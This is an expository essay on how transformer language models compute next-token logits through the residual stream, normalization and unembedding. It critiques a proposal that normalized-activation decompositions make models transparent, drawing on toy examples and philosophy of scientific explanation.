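# Do normalized-activation decompositions explain what a model does? Standards for mechanistic claims

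## How a language model turns a hidden state into a word

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats.

When people call such a model a black box, they usually mean that nobody understands what most of its intermediate values do, even though anyone who has its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can read every one of those values.

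Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work on this. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the task to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code, and at the time they thought they were very far from doing this for a large model. A 2026 proposal, however, claims that normalization, a routine rescaling step, already makes these models transparent. Judging that claim requires some understanding of the models' computations, most of which are additions and multiplications.

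### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer holds a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each token position at each layer. Each coordinate of the list is a *dimension*. To get the first hidden state at a position, the model looks up the token's row in its embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and hidden states of 2,880 dimensions for both models.

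A token has the same embedding row wherever it occurs, so "bank" starts from identical numbers in a sentence about a pond and in a sentence about a loan. The difference between the two uses has to come from the layers above the embedding (24 in the smaller gpt-oss model, 36 in the larger). Each layer changes the hidden state by adding to it twice.

The first addition comes from attention. For the current position, the layer scores every position up to and including that one. Each score is the dot product of a *query* computed from the current hidden state and a *key* computed from the hidden state at the position being scored. The layer converts the scores into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted sum of a third set of vectors (the *values*), multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the current hidden state. Several attention *heads* do this in parallel, 64 of them in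 each gpt-oss layer. Attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*), so anything that "pond" contributes to "bank" has to come through attention.

The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, also called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix that returns the list to its original size. gpt-oss is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many such networks (128 in the larger version), and a small router selects four of them for each token. The layer still adds their output to the hidden state.

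Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything the attention and feed-forward steps have added so far. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

### Normalization

One step is missing from that account. Layers generally do not take in the hidden state as it stands but a rescaled copy of it. The usual rule for the rescaling is now RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced. For a hidden state x with n dimensions:

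RMS(x) = √( (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n )

RMSNorm(x)_d = g_d · x_d / RMS(x)

The gain g_d is one learned number per dimension, fixed after training. The model computes the RMS (root mean square) separately for each hidden state. If every number in x doubles, the RMS doubles too and the output stays the same. So RMSNorm discards the vector's length but keeps its direction until it applies the gain.

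The RMS is the Euclidean length divided by √n, so dividing a vector by its RMS leaves a vector of length √n, about 54 for gpt-oss. Dividing by the Euclidean length would leave a vector of length 1. This constant factor doesn't matter when reading numbers off a trained model, because the proportions between dimensions are the same either way. But it made a difference in training. When Zhang and Sennrich tried the Euclidean length in a translation model, the model scored 20.7 on BLEU (a standard measure of overlap with human translations), against 22.4 with RMSNorm and 21.7 with no normalization.

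The older rule, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean:

LayerNorm(x)_d = g_d · (x_d − μ) / σ + b_d

Here μ is the mean of the n numbers, σ is their standard deviation, and b_d is a second learned number, the bias, which some versions leave out. Subtracting the mean from every coordinate changes the vector's direction, as *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 16* illustrates with a two-dimensional case, while dividing by σ changes only its length. Before gain and bias, the coordinates of LayerNorm's output always sum to zero and the output has length √n; the post *Layer Normalization is a hyperspherical projection* has a short proof.

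Zhang and Sennrich dropped the mean because it took computing time, and found that quality was about the same without it. Most developers of open-weight models have done the same. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) names the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families as examples. Both rules are meant to make training go smoothly by keeping the numbers in a suitable range.

It also makes a difference where in the layer the rescaling happens. In most current models, each attention or feed-forward block reads a normalized copy of the stream but adds its update to the unnormalized original:

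x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

This arrangement is called *pre-norm*, and *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes it as the default in modern language models. The 2017 transformer instead normalized after each addition, which rescaled the stream itself. In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the stream as it passes through the blocks, and its length tends to grow with depth, a side effect that *The Unseen Bias* (2025) calls well documented. Normalization removes this length from the copy that each block reads, but the block adds its update to the stream itself, which keeps its length.

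There are exceptions. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of each block, and OLMo 2 normalizes only the output. The recent DeepSeek models depart further from the standard design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using "hyper-connections" to strengthen the plain residual addition, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that several residual streams therefore run side by side between blocks. Anyone writing a formula for the hidden state of such a model must first decide which stream, or which mixture of streams, it describes.

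### From the last hidden state to a token

After the last layer, a pre-norm model applies one more normalization and multiplies the result by the *unembedding matrix*, also called the LM head. This matrix has one column of weights per token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies each dimension of the normalized hidden state z by the matching weight in that token's column and adds up the products. The total is the token's *logit*:

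u_t = W₁,t · z₁ + W₂,t · z₂ + … + Wₙ,t · zₙ

According to Jurafsky and Martin, language models commonly reuse the embedding matrix, transposed, to score possible next tokens. The gpt-oss models seem to use separate matrices instead. OpenAI counts 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together, which matches the total for two matrices of 201,088 by 2,880.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over the vocabulary:

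p_t = e^(u_t) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + … )

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. A sampling rule then either picks the most likely token (*greedy* decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. This calculation uses only the hidden state at the last position, but attention has already added information from all the earlier positions to that state.

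### A model with three dimensions

Suppose a toy model has three dimensions and a vocabulary of two tokens, "mat" and "rug". After "the cat sat on the", its last hidden state is (1, −5, 7). The squares add up to 75 and their mean is 25, so the RMS is 5. Let the learned gains be 2, 1 and 0.5.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 1 | −5 | 7 | |
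| Divided by the RMS | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.4 | |
| Multiplied by the gain | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.7 | |
| Unembedding weights for "mat" | 3 | −1 | 1 | |
| Products for "mat" | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Unembedding weights for "rug" | −1 | −2 | 1 | |
| Products for "rug" | −0.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Softmax turns 2.9 and 2.3 into probabilities of about 65% for "mat" and 35% for "rug". A hidden state of (2, −10, 14) would have an RMS of 10 and produce exactly the same logits.

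The gain does not have to be a separate step. Multiplying it into the weights for "mat" gives (6, −1, 0.5), and applying these new weights to the row above the gain gives 2.9 again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes folding normalization weights into the next matrix as a way to simplify analysis. The division by 5 cannot be folded in this way, because the 5 is computed from all three dimensions of this particular hidden state. Changing any one dimension would change the scale of the other two.

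If we replace RMSNorm with LayerNorm without a bias and keep everything else the same, the prediction flips to "rug". LayerNorm subtracts the mean of (1, −5, 7), which is 1, to get (0, −6, 6), then divides by the standard deviation, which is about 4.9. The first dimension is now exactly zero. The logits become 1.84 for "mat" and 3.06 for "rug", giving "rug" a probability of about 77%. Nobody would make this swap in a real model without retraining it, because the weights have adapted to the rule they trained with. Still, the example shows that a dimension's "normalized value" is well defined only if we specify the normalization rule and whether the value includes the gain.

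### Dimensions and neurons

People use "neuron" loosely for any number inside a network, and in a discussion of hidden states this causes real confusion. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for the values inside a feed-forward network just after the nonlinear function, and speak of dimensions or units elsewhere. Written out in their terms, the update from a feed-forward network is a sum over its neurons:

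update = n₁ · w₁ + n₂ · w₂ + …

Each n is the value of one neuron, a single number, and each w is a fixed vector with as many entries as the hidden state. Each neuron has its own input weights, which determine its value for a given hidden state, and its own output weights, which determine what the network adds to the stream as a result. This addition generally changes every dimension of the stream.

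A dimension of the residual stream has no nonlinear function and no such weights. Its value is a sum to which the embedding and every attention head and neuron in the layers below may have contributed. Far more components contribute to the stream than it has dimensions. The 2017 transformer had 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons in each feed-forward layer, a ratio of four to one, which Elhage and colleagues describe as typical. By their count, the stream halfway through a 50-layer model has received the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

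So if a neuron is active mostly on legal text, we can't conclude anything from that about dimension 1,407 of the hidden state. Whether a dimension represents anything by itself is a separate question, and it is harder to answer if models store more features than they have dimensions (researchers call this *superposition*). The −5 in the toy hidden state could come from one neuron with a large value, or it could be what remains after thousands of additions that mostly cancelled out.

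## The proposal that normalized activations make models transparent

YingXu Wang made the proposal in 2026, in two preprints and a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. Wang ends the post by claiming that a language model is one normalization step away from transparent. According to the proposal, we can divide a hidden state by its length, read each dimension's contribution from the result, and use those contributions to explain why the model answered as it did. Wang often calls these dimensions "neurons", though they are not the neurons of a feed-forward network.

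### From length to proportions

Wang thinks most people miss the significance of normalization, which they regard as a trick for stable training. Some form of it has become standard in almost all neural networks since Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization at Google in 2015. Wang argues that a vector has only a length and a direction, so if the network throws away the length before it computes anything, whatever it computes with must be in the direction.

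What does a direction consist of? The post works through the vector (2, 4, 5). Its length is √(4 + 16 + 25), or about 6.71, and dividing by this gives (0.298, 0.596, 0.745). All that survives is the ratio 2 : 4 : 5. Wang's image is of pushing a box: the first axis pushes by 2, the second by 4, the third by 5, and the direction is what the pushes produce together. This leads to the formula at the centre of the proposal:

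s_d = v_d / ‖v‖

Here v_d is the value of dimension d and ‖v‖ is the length of the whole hidden state. Wang interprets s_d, the normalized contribution, as how much dimension d contributes to the current representation. In the example, the third dimension contributes the most. One of the preprints writes the formula as ± |v_d| / ‖v‖, which is equivalent if the sign is that of v_d. According to Wang, the sign gives a dimension's polarity on some "semantic axis" and the size gives its strength.

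Neural networks are nonlinear, which raises the worry that nobody can cleanly divide up the credit for what they produce. Wang replies that the formula doesn't depend on how the vector was computed, since any list of numbers has a length and a direction unless it is all zeros. This is correct, and it is why the formula applies so widely. It also means that s_d is the same for (2, 4, 5) whatever process produced those numbers.

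### Two questions about a dimension

Wang proposes s_d as a measure of how much a dimension contributes to the hidden state at any layer. To measure how much the dimension raises or lowers a particular token's logit, Wang multiplies the dimension's normalized value by the token's weight for that dimension in the unembedding matrix.

The toy model from the previous section shows how much the two answers can differ. Its hidden state was (1, −5, 7), with a length of about 8.66. The pushes below include the model's gain and RMS scaling so that they add up to the real logits.

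| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized contribution s_d | 0.12 | −0.58 | 0.81 |
| Push on "mat" | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Push on "rug" | −0.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Advantage to "mat" | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0 |

Dimension 3 makes up most of the hidden state but doesn't affect the choice between the two tokens, because it pushes both equally. Dimension 1 is the smallest of the three but contributes the most toward "mat". Ranking the dimensions by s_d would therefore get their importance to the output backwards. The second calculation, which Wang includes, is the one to use for questions about the model's answer.

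A real model has many more tokens in its vocabulary. Wang describes each dimension as a control axis that moves probability mass across the entire vocabulary at once. In gpt-oss, that would mean about 579 million pushes for every token the model produces, one for each pair of a dimension and a vocabulary token.

### Tokens as landmarks on a sphere

Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere (a hypersphere in more than three dimensions). Wang also places the vocabulary on this sphere by dividing each token's vector in the unembedding matrix by its length. Each layer moves the hidden state across the sphere, and after each layer the reader can look up the nearest token. Wang describes each layer as a nearest-neighbour search, and one of the preprints calls neural networks "high-dimensional navigators".

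Wang also describes the transformer's components in geometric terms. Attention scores measure the angle between a query and a key, and the attention output moves the current point a small step towards the more relevant directions. The residual addition is a "probe" that moves the point off the surface of the sphere, and the next normalization is a "confirmation" that brings it back. Wang concedes that LayerNorm and RMSNorm only approximate this geometry.

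Before this proposal, *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) had already described words as particles that travel over a hypersphere from one word to the next. In its example, a model must complete the phrase "Traveling Words", and the particle for "Traveling" moves layer by layer to the region closest to "Words". The paper includes some details that Wang leaves out. The gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, the bias moves it off centre, and the updates go to the unnormalized residual stream. Molina then probed a small GPT-2 model and reported clear query–key patterns in its early layers and attention heads that specialized in particular subjects in the deeper ones.

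Wang's own reference point is a later design. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, built a transformer for which the sphere is more than a way of looking at it. They removed the usual normalization layers and instead rescaled the hidden state itself to length 1 after every update:

h ← Norm(h + α · (h_A − h))

In this rule, h_A is the attention block's output, also rescaled to length 1, and α is a learned list of step sizes, one per dimension. The feed-forward network's output updates the hidden state in the same way, so each layer makes two updates. The vectors inside the weight matrices are also rescaled to length 1 after every training step, so that multiplying a hidden state by a matrix computes cosines. This didn't fix the lengths of queries and keys, so Loshchilov and colleagues had to normalize those separately. They also gave each token a learned multiplier for its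 logit, because cosines lie between -1 and 1, and logits that close together would not allow a confident prediction.

An ordinary pre-norm transformer has none of nGPT's changes by default, and nothing keeps the vectors in its residual stream or weight matrices at a fixed length. nGPT is evidence that a language model can work with these vectors constrained to a sphere, and the changes it needed are a fair measure of how far other models are from meeting that constraint.

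The post also cites nGPT for learning nearly 20 times faster, which is the top of the reported range. For models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the speed-up in training tokens was about 4, 10 and 20 times at context lengths of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. More recently, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) report in *Training nGPT* that a model with 30 billion parameters needed roughly half as many training tokens as its unnormalized counterpart (both were hybrids that combine attention with another kind of layer, Mamba-2). These figures measure how quickly a network learns, and a network could learn faster without becoming easier to interpret.

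Mathematicians also use the sphere. In *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, Karagodin et al. model tokens as particles interacting on it and show that normalization regulates their speed. They use this to compare normalization schemes, including pre-norm and nGPT, by how tokens cluster and how representations collapse across layers. Wang makes a stronger claim for the same picture, that it explains why a model gives a particular answer.

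### Five claims that can fail separately

Wang presents all this as a single argument, but a reader could accept some of it and reject the rest. It contains at least these claims:

1. Any nonzero vector equals its length times a direction, and s_d is the d-th coordinate of that direction.
2. In a normalized network, length serves only numerical stability, and everything meaningful is in the direction.
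3. Single dimensions are meaningful units.
4. The trajectory of hidden states, together with each dimension's pushes, shows why the model answers as it does.
5. All of this holds for every architecture that uses normalization.

Claim 1 is an identity, so it needs no evidence. It also holds for a list of monthly rainfall figures, which is a reason not to expect it alone to explain much.

Claim 2 is about networks, and Wang is not entirely consistent about it. In one abstract, length serves "purely as a stability mechanism". In the other, it is a "stability/confidence scalar", and Wang also describes magnitude as confidence in the post. A model's confidence seems like something an explanation of its output should mention, so if length records confidence, it does more than keep the numbers stable.

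Other researchers' work gives decent support to a weaker version of the claim, that direction carries most of what matters. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a hidden state. On all four concept datasets, probes given only the direction did almost as well as probes given the full hidden state, while probes given only the length stayed close to chance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares two ways of damaging a part of the residual stream. Scrambling its direction disrupted the model's predictions far more than shrinking it did, both in a single pass and over a longer continuation. These results make the weaker claim plausible, but they don't show that direction carries everything that matters, and four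 concept datasets don't cover everything a model might encode in length.

Linear probe results also don't support claim 3, although the proposal moves directly from one to the other. A linear probe computes a weighted sum over all the dimensions, so its success shows that the information is in the direction as a whole. That information could be spread over a thousand coordinates, none of which means anything alone. Wang accepts that networks exhibit superposition and explains it by "limited dimensional capacity", which is close to how researchers define it. But if several features share a dimension, it is hard to see how the value of that dimension could isolate one semantic contribution.

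Wang says more specifically that some units detect the format of symbols, such as numbers, code or punctuation, and others detect words that occur together, as in "animal + is + a". On this account, the "dog neuron" of an earlier method, Davies's Flash Interpretability, only picks up a pattern of co-occurring words and doesn't detect the concept of a dog. This might be right, but it is an empirical hypothesis about trained networks, so it needs evidence from them.

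Only Claim 4, if true, would mean that a model is transparent in the sense people care about, and Wang argues for it least. A list of the hidden state's positions, with the nearest token to each, shows where the state was after every layer. Wang takes it as obvious that someone who has this list and each dimension's pushes understands why the hidden state moved there.

Claim 5 is very broad. Wang extends the result to all normalized networks "regardless of architecture, task, or training method", and the other preprint lists mixture-of-experts models, vision transformers, autoencoders and neural ODEs (networks that treat the passage through layers as a differential equation). Batch normalization, the first method in the post's history, doesn't fit the claim well because it rescales each dimension using that dimension's mean and spread over a batch of examples, rather than dividing each vector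 by its own length. Transformers can also perform well without normalization. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu (2025) replaced the normalization layers with a function that squashes each number separately, and the resulting models matched or beat their normalized counterparts in both language and vision. Wang could fairly reply that the claim never covered such models, but then separating direction from length can't be essential to how transformers represent meaning.

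### What Wang offers as evidence

The post supports the identity with a worked example, which is enough. For its other claims, it reinterprets the attention formula and invites readers to take their own models apart. It reports no prompt, output or hidden state from any model. The two abstracts mention proofs and discoveries, but neither names a model, a dataset or a measured result. A proof could establish claim 1, and perhaps parts of claim 5 for a well-defined class of networks. It could not establish that a trained network has units for punctuation, because that depends on what training produced.

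One of the abstracts also calls the work the first rigorous mathematical analysis of the formula. That is hard to accept because Molina derived the geometry of LayerNorm in 2023 and credited an earlier proof by Brody and colleagues.

The proposal is still appealing. Computing s_d for a whole hidden state of gpt-oss takes one length calculation and 2,880 divisions, and it does not require training a second network to interpret the first. The decomposition is also exact, because multiplying each s_d by the length gives back the original hidden state.

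Anyone with an open-weight model can test the proposal's more ambitious parts. If a supposed dog neuron really responds to the pattern "animal + is + a", it should respond about as strongly to "a hamster is a", and it should not activate when a dog appears in a sentence with a different structure.

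## The difference between describing a trajectory and explaining an output

The dog-neuron test changes the sentence and checks how the model responds. Even the most detailed record of the hidden states on the original sentence could not replace this test. Philosophers of science have disagreed for decades about what turns a description into an explanation, but their accounts are precise enough to apply to Wang's proposal.

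### Deriving the output from premises

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives the classical account of explanation, which aims to separate answers to "why?" from answers to "what?". One of its examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms, and its level climbs because it expands more than glass does. This explanation combines facts about the situation (a glass tube, mercury inside, hot water outside) with general laws about how glass and mercury respond to heat, and together they entail what happened.

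Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

1. The description of the event follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

They added that someone who had known the premises in time could have predicted the event. By this standard, "the car turned over because a tyre blew out" is incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blown tyre alone.

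Wang's trajectory, the list of hidden states, fails the second condition because it contains no laws. We can get the state after layer 12 from it only by looking it up. The pushes on each token do better. We can deduce every logit from the last hidden state, the gains and the unembedding weights, and if we count the model's own arithmetic as a law, Hempel and Oppenheim might accept the derivation. But it covers only the last step, so to predict an output this way we would first have to run the model through all its layers, which leaves very little to predict.

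We could start the derivation earlier, from the prompt. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss an argument by Erasmus and colleagues that neural networks already have explanations of the classical type. The network's configuration serves as the law, the input is the particular circumstance, and the output follows. If this is right, we already have an explanation for every output of every network whose weights we know, with or without normalization. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network's configuration is a law, and they point out that researchers in the field don't explain networks this way. A more basic problem is that the explanation consists of the entire model, and giving someone the weights of gpt-oss would not help them understand an answer that puzzled them.

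We can also deduce things from facts that don't explain them. As Schuster and Boge recount, critics of the classical account noticed that we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, but we can also deduce the pole's height from its shadow and the same angle. The shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. Similarly, the 201,088 logits of gpt-oss give 201,088 equations for the 2,880 numbers in the normalized hidden state, so anyone with the unembedding matrix could almost certainly deduce that state from the logits. But the logits don't explain the state, since the model computes them from it.

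### Two machines on the same path

James Woodward (2003) handles the flagpole example by asking what would change if something else did. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by tilting the ground would not change the pole's height. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, summarizes Woodward's view that an explanation lets us say how a system would behave under other circumstances or interventions, as well as how it does behave. Woodward calls these "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, and a deeper explanation answers more of them.

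A toy example shows why a trajectory can't answer them. Suppose two machines each hold a hidden state with two dimensions, x₁ and x₂, and add a vector to it at each layer. Machine A always adds (0, 1). Machine B adds (0, x₁), so its update depends on the current value of x₁. Both machines output "up" if the final x₂ is positive and "down" if it is negative.

| Starting state | Machine A after one layer | Machine B after one layer |
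|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1), "up" | (1, 1), "up" |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 1), "up" | (−1, −1), "down" |

Suppose we have recorded only the first row. Wang's normalized contributions go from (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71) in both machines. If the unembedding weights are (0, 1) for "up" and (0, −1) for "down", the pushes are also the same in both, and the second dimension accounts for the whole difference between the two logits.

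That is a fair summary of machine A, where the first dimension never matters, but it is badly misleading for machine B. There, the first dimension decided the outcome because the layer copied its value into the second. Someone who took the pushes as the explanation would say that the first dimension played no part, and would wrongly expect the output to stay the same when its sign was flipped.

Dividing the path more finely doesn't help, because the two machines' paths are identical and any calculation on them gives identical results. A longer path doesn't help either. After 36 layers from (1, 0), both machines are at (1, 36). We could collect a thousand recordings from different starting points and still not know which machine we had, if the first dimension was 1 in all of them. A single recording from (−1, 0) would tell the two apart, but it wouldn't rule out a machine that adds (0, x₁³),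 which matches machine B in both rows of the table.

As a defender of the proposal could point out, we don't have to guess an open-weight model's rule from its path, because we have the weights. Anyone with the weights can also answer any what-if question about inputs by running the model on a different prompt, but that answer doesn't use the decomposition of the first run. Something can also give the right answers without being an explanation, since otherwise every working computer program would be its own explanation.

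An explanation has to be much simpler than the model while still letting us work out what the model would do. Schuster and Boge, following the philosopher Anders Søgaard, describe this as a trade-off. A complete description of a network is the most faithful account of it, but it is too complex for anyone to understand, and every simplification loses some detail. How much detail we can leave out depends on what we want to know.

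### Why this token and not another?

Someone who asks "Why did the model say 'mat'?" usually has an alternative in mind. They may have expected "rug", or they may be surprised that the model didn't say something absurd. Philosophers call the set of alternatives the *contrast class*, and a different contrast class can require a different answer.

We can illustrate this by adding a third token, "moon", to the toy model with "mat" and "rug". With unembedding weights of 3, −1 and −3, "moon" has a logit of 0.1, compared with 2.9 for "mat" and 2.3 for "rug". The table shows how much each dimension favours "mat" over each of the other two tokens.

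| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mat" over "rug" | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "mat" over "moon" | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Dimension 3 contributes nothing to the difference between "mat" and "rug" but accounts for the entire difference between "mat" and "moon". So we can't say which dimension mattered most for "mat" without knowing the alternative.

The contrast can also be between two prompts. Someone might ask why the model says "mat" after "the cat sat on the" but "rug" after "the dog sat on the". The unembedding weights are the same in both runs, so the answer must lie in how the changed word affected the hidden state across the layers. A list of pushes at the end of the network leaves that out. Or someone might ask why the model refused a request when it could have helped. The two responses would differ over hundreds of tokens, so a breakdown of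 the first token would probably not satisfy anyone.

In the two-token version of the toy model, "rug" has a probability of about 35%, so random sampling will pick it roughly one time in three. When it does, nothing in the hidden state explains why it picked "rug" rather than "mat". We can explain the 35%, but the random number generator determines which token is drawn. Hempel and Oppenheim left statistical laws out of their account because such laws raise problems of their own. For language models, it is more practical to explain the logits or the probabilities than the token that was drawn.

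Some philosophers make this dependence on the question central to explanation. Schuster and Boge quote Bas van Fraassen, who held that explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and that earlier philosophers went wrong by leaving out the context. On this pragmatic view, no explanation is best for every purpose.

The pragmatic view helps Wang only with the question of which dimensions of the last hidden state favoured "mat" over "rug", and by how much. The pushes give a complete and exact answer to that question, but the pragmatic view doesn't let us give the same answer to someone who asked something else. Craver accepts that the context determines which information is relevant, and adds that once we fix the context, relevance is an objective matter. Someone who wants to know what about the prompt led the model to "mat" can't learn this from the sizes of the final pushes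 in any context.

### Parts that correspond to real parts

Craver's own account concerns mechanisms, and it begins with models that predict well but explain nothing. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles gave the positions of the planets in the night sky, but nobody now thinks the circles are why planets move as they do. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, but not the reason it emits them. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse drew on established laws of physics and chemistry and reproduced many electrical properties of many kinds of neurons, yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that it was not an explanation. Craver agrees, and holds that it became part of one only as later researchers worked out the underlying mechanism.

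Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if it maps plausibly onto the mechanism responsible. The model's variables have to correspond to real parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables have to correspond to causal relations between those parts.

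Wang's proposal arguably meets half of this rule. Unlike Ptolemy's circles, the dimensions of a hidden state are real, in the sense that the model stores those numbers and computes with them. Whether they are useful parts to pick out is a question for a later section. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that we shouldn't assume a network has one true decomposition, and that we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, most researchers' preference for other units is no objection to Wang's choice.

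The proposal does much worse on dependencies. The formula for s_d relates the hidden state after layer 12 only to a rescaled copy of itself. An explanation would have to relate that state to the state after layer 13, because the attention heads and neurons in between determine what gets added. Looking up the nearest token at every layer labels each point of the path but doesn't relate one state to the next.

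Wang does describe what happens between layers, but often with words that Craver warns about. Craver calls terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent" *filler terms* when they stand for some activity that nobody has specified. They are harmless as placeholders, but people who forget that the details are missing have only an illusion of understanding. Wang's "probe" and "confirmation" aren't filler terms, because they refer to well-defined steps, the residual addition and the normalization. But the claim that a unit "detects" a pattern of words implies some process by which the earlier layers find the pattern and set the unit's value, and Wang doesn't say what that process is.

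Missing details do not by themselves disqualify an explanation. Craver places mechanistic models on a scale from rough sketches to ideally complete descriptions, and thinks few if any models are complete. A complete one would be too unwieldy for prediction and would not enlighten anybody. Wang could present the proposal as a sketch, to be filled in with an account of what each layer does. Wang would then be proposing a research programme and claiming much less than transparency.

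### A chip with every transistor recorded

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a version of the idea that enough data would make an explanation obvious. They studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in the Atari games console. Another team had reverse-engineered the chip from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of complete, noise-free data per second, which they analysed with the standard methods of neuroscience.

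They chose a system for which they already knew what a good explanation looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, perhaps by adding the numbers in two registers and storing the result. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students routinely learn all this.

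The analyses found plenty of structure and very little of that. Some of the results were:

- **Removing transistors.** Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 186 transistors were essential to exactly one game. A neuroscientist might announce the discovery of the Donkey Kong transistor. In fact, the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and none of them is specialized for a game.
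- **Tuning curves.** A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. The five that the paper displays have no direct role in setting the brightness.
- **Predictive influence.** A method called Granger causality checks whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But for Pitfall, it found no influence in the other direction, which also exists.
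- **Dimensionality reduction.** They compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components and compared these with 25 known signals. Some components closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. So the method recovered real variables, but Jonas and Kording thought that this gave no very important insight into how the chip processes information.

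We can also apply Wang's formula to the chip. We represent the chip's state at one moment as a vector of 3,510 ones and zeros, where a one means that the transistor is on. If 900 transistors are on, the vector's Euclidean length is 30, so each of them gets a normalized contribution of 1/30 and the others get zero. The decomposition is exact, but it only lists which transistors are on and how many there are. The values in a language model are continuous, so their proportions carry more information, but exactness didn't help us understand the chip.

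Jonas and Kording acknowledge most of the study's limits. A processor is not a brain (or a language model). They simulated only the first ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, so the chip never did most of what it can do. They think the lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained some. The study still shows that a complete record of a system's states, analyzed with a set of respectable methods, can leave us well short of knowing how the system works. It doesn't prove that recordings are useless or that no method could work. Interventions can also mislead, as they did here when transistors were removed.

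### Faithful to the output or to the computation

Interpretability researchers call an explanation "faithful" in at least two senses. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) describes two, crediting the distinction to Ayonrinde and Jaburi. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if its internal steps match the model's as well. In this second sense, the explanation is an algorithm that produces its own values for each layer, and it is faithful to the extent that these closely match the model's activations on inputs from some data distribution.

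One of Craver's examples, the slide rule, illustrates the distinction. A slide rule is two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, and it multiplies numbers correctly, so its outputs match those of a person who is good at arithmetic. But most people don't multiply by adding logarithms, so studying a slide rule wouldn't show how they do it.

Wang's trajectory agrees perfectly with the model's activations because it consists of them. But this definition of faithfulness applies to algorithms, and the trajectory is a recording that contains no values for any other input. The pushes have a similar limitation, because we can't compute them for a new prompt until the model has processed it.

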